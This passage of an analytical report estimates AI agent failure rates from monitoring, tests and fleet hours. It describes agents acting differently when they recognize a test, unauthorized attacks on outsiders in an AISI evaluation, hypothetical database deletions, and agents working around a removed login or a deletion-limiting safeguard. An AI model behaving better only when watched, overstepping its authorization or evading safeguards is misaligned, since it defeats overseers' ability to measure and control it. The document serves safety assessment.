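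Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents covers far more work, but the 100,000 or so transcripts it flags each week are not confirmed failures. If one in a thousand were a major failure, there would be about 5,200 a year, 52 times the proposed limit. If one in 100,000 were, there would be about 52, which is within the limit. The monitor may also miss failures, so Anthropic would have to plant some to measure how many it catches. To compare its record with a limit, a company would need to publish its confirmed failures by severity, its agent-hours and its monitor's miss rate.

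### Why test rates are not deployment rates

Applying AISI's result to ordinary work gives an implausibly high estimate. If each run lasted an hour and Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents behaved the same way, they would take unauthorized action against outsiders in more than 21 million agent-hours a year, which monitors would be unlikely to miss.

Part of the difference comes from the task. AISI had asked the agents to hack something, whereas most agents write code or answer questions. Testers also remove safeguards to find out what a model can do without them, and OpenAI's experiments suggest this makes a large difference. Estimating the failure rate in real use therefore means multiplying the test rate by two uncertain numbers: the share of real work that resembles the test and the chance that the safeguards fail.

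Tests can also understate the risk. Users find wordings that testers never tried, and an agent may behave better when it recognizes a test. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a database on one opportunity in 1,000 when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten, 10,000 simulated opportunities will produce about one deletion instead of ten. If it recognizes every test, they will produce none, and the 3/n rule will wrongly put the rate below 3 × 10^-4, less than a third of the true rate. Running more tests would then lower the bound further, while the true rate stayed the same.

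The error can go the other way if an agent believes everything it meets is part of an exercise, because it may then attack a target it would leave alone in deployment. This is one possible explanation for AISI's result, since the agents were solving a challenge and may have thought real organizations were part of it.

A company can make an agent less likely to recognize a test by building tests from records of real work, with the same tools, files and instructions, up to the moment the agent has to decide. It can also compare how often agents make minor mistakes in tests and in deployment. If the two rates differ tenfold for mistakes common enough to count, the company should not trust the test rate for rare ones. Matching rates would be weaker evidence that the test rate is reliable, because an agent might behave differently only when the stakes are high.

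### Models that last only months

Downer considers airliners' decades of service the real source of confidence in their safety. AI models do not stay in use long enough to build up such a record, and the record starts over with each new model. If a company replaces a model after six months, 30,000 copies will have run for about 131 million agent-hours. If none of them fails hazardously, the company can conclude only that the rate of hazardous failures is below 2.3 × 10^-8 per agent-hour, which is six times the limit.

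However, agent fleets accumulate hours quickly. Three million agents would run for three billion hours in six weeks, enough to support the airliner limit of 10^-9 if nothing failed. Whether a larger fleet helps depends on the kind of limit. The table shows how long a fleet would have to run without a failure to support three different limits.

| Agents running at once | Human baseline, 2 × 10^-7 per hour | Airliner limit, 10^-9 per hour | One hazardous failure a year in the whole fleet |
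|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3 weeks | 11 years | 3 years |
| 300,000 | 2 days | 14 months | 3 years |
| 3 million | 5 hours | 6 weeks | 3 years |

If the limit is a fixed rate per hour, a larger fleet accumulates the necessary hours sooner, so a company could compare a new model with human workers within weeks of release. If the limit is a fixed number of failures a year, the allowed rate falls as the fleet grows, which cancels this advantage. The company then needs three years of experience with a model it will probably replace after one year.

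Accumulating hours quickly has other drawbacks. Even a very large number of hours provides little evidence about joint failures. The evidence also arrives after release, so the failures affect the company's customers. A staged release that protected them would collect the hours more slowly.

Some experience may carry over from one model to the next, since a company often uses similar training methods and fixes problems it found earlier. If ten successive models had run without a hazardous failure, and the next one were of the same kind, the company could be 95 percent confident that the new model's chance of having such a failure was below about 26 percent. That bound is too weak to support any of the stricter limits. A new model may also be more capable than the earlier ones, which would make the comparison less reliable.

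Repeating the tests for each model is easier than waiting for a service record. Levy and Perl recommend recertifying a system after every significant update, and their method is automated. The forecasting methods can also be repeated, although each new model needs new measurements.

Safeguards outside the model can stay in place for longer. For example, a company can keep the same program for limiting database deletions while it replaces its agents, so the program's record would grow with every model. But that record would cover only the models used so far. A more capable agent might find a way around the program, just as OpenAI's agents found a workaround after the company removed their shared login.
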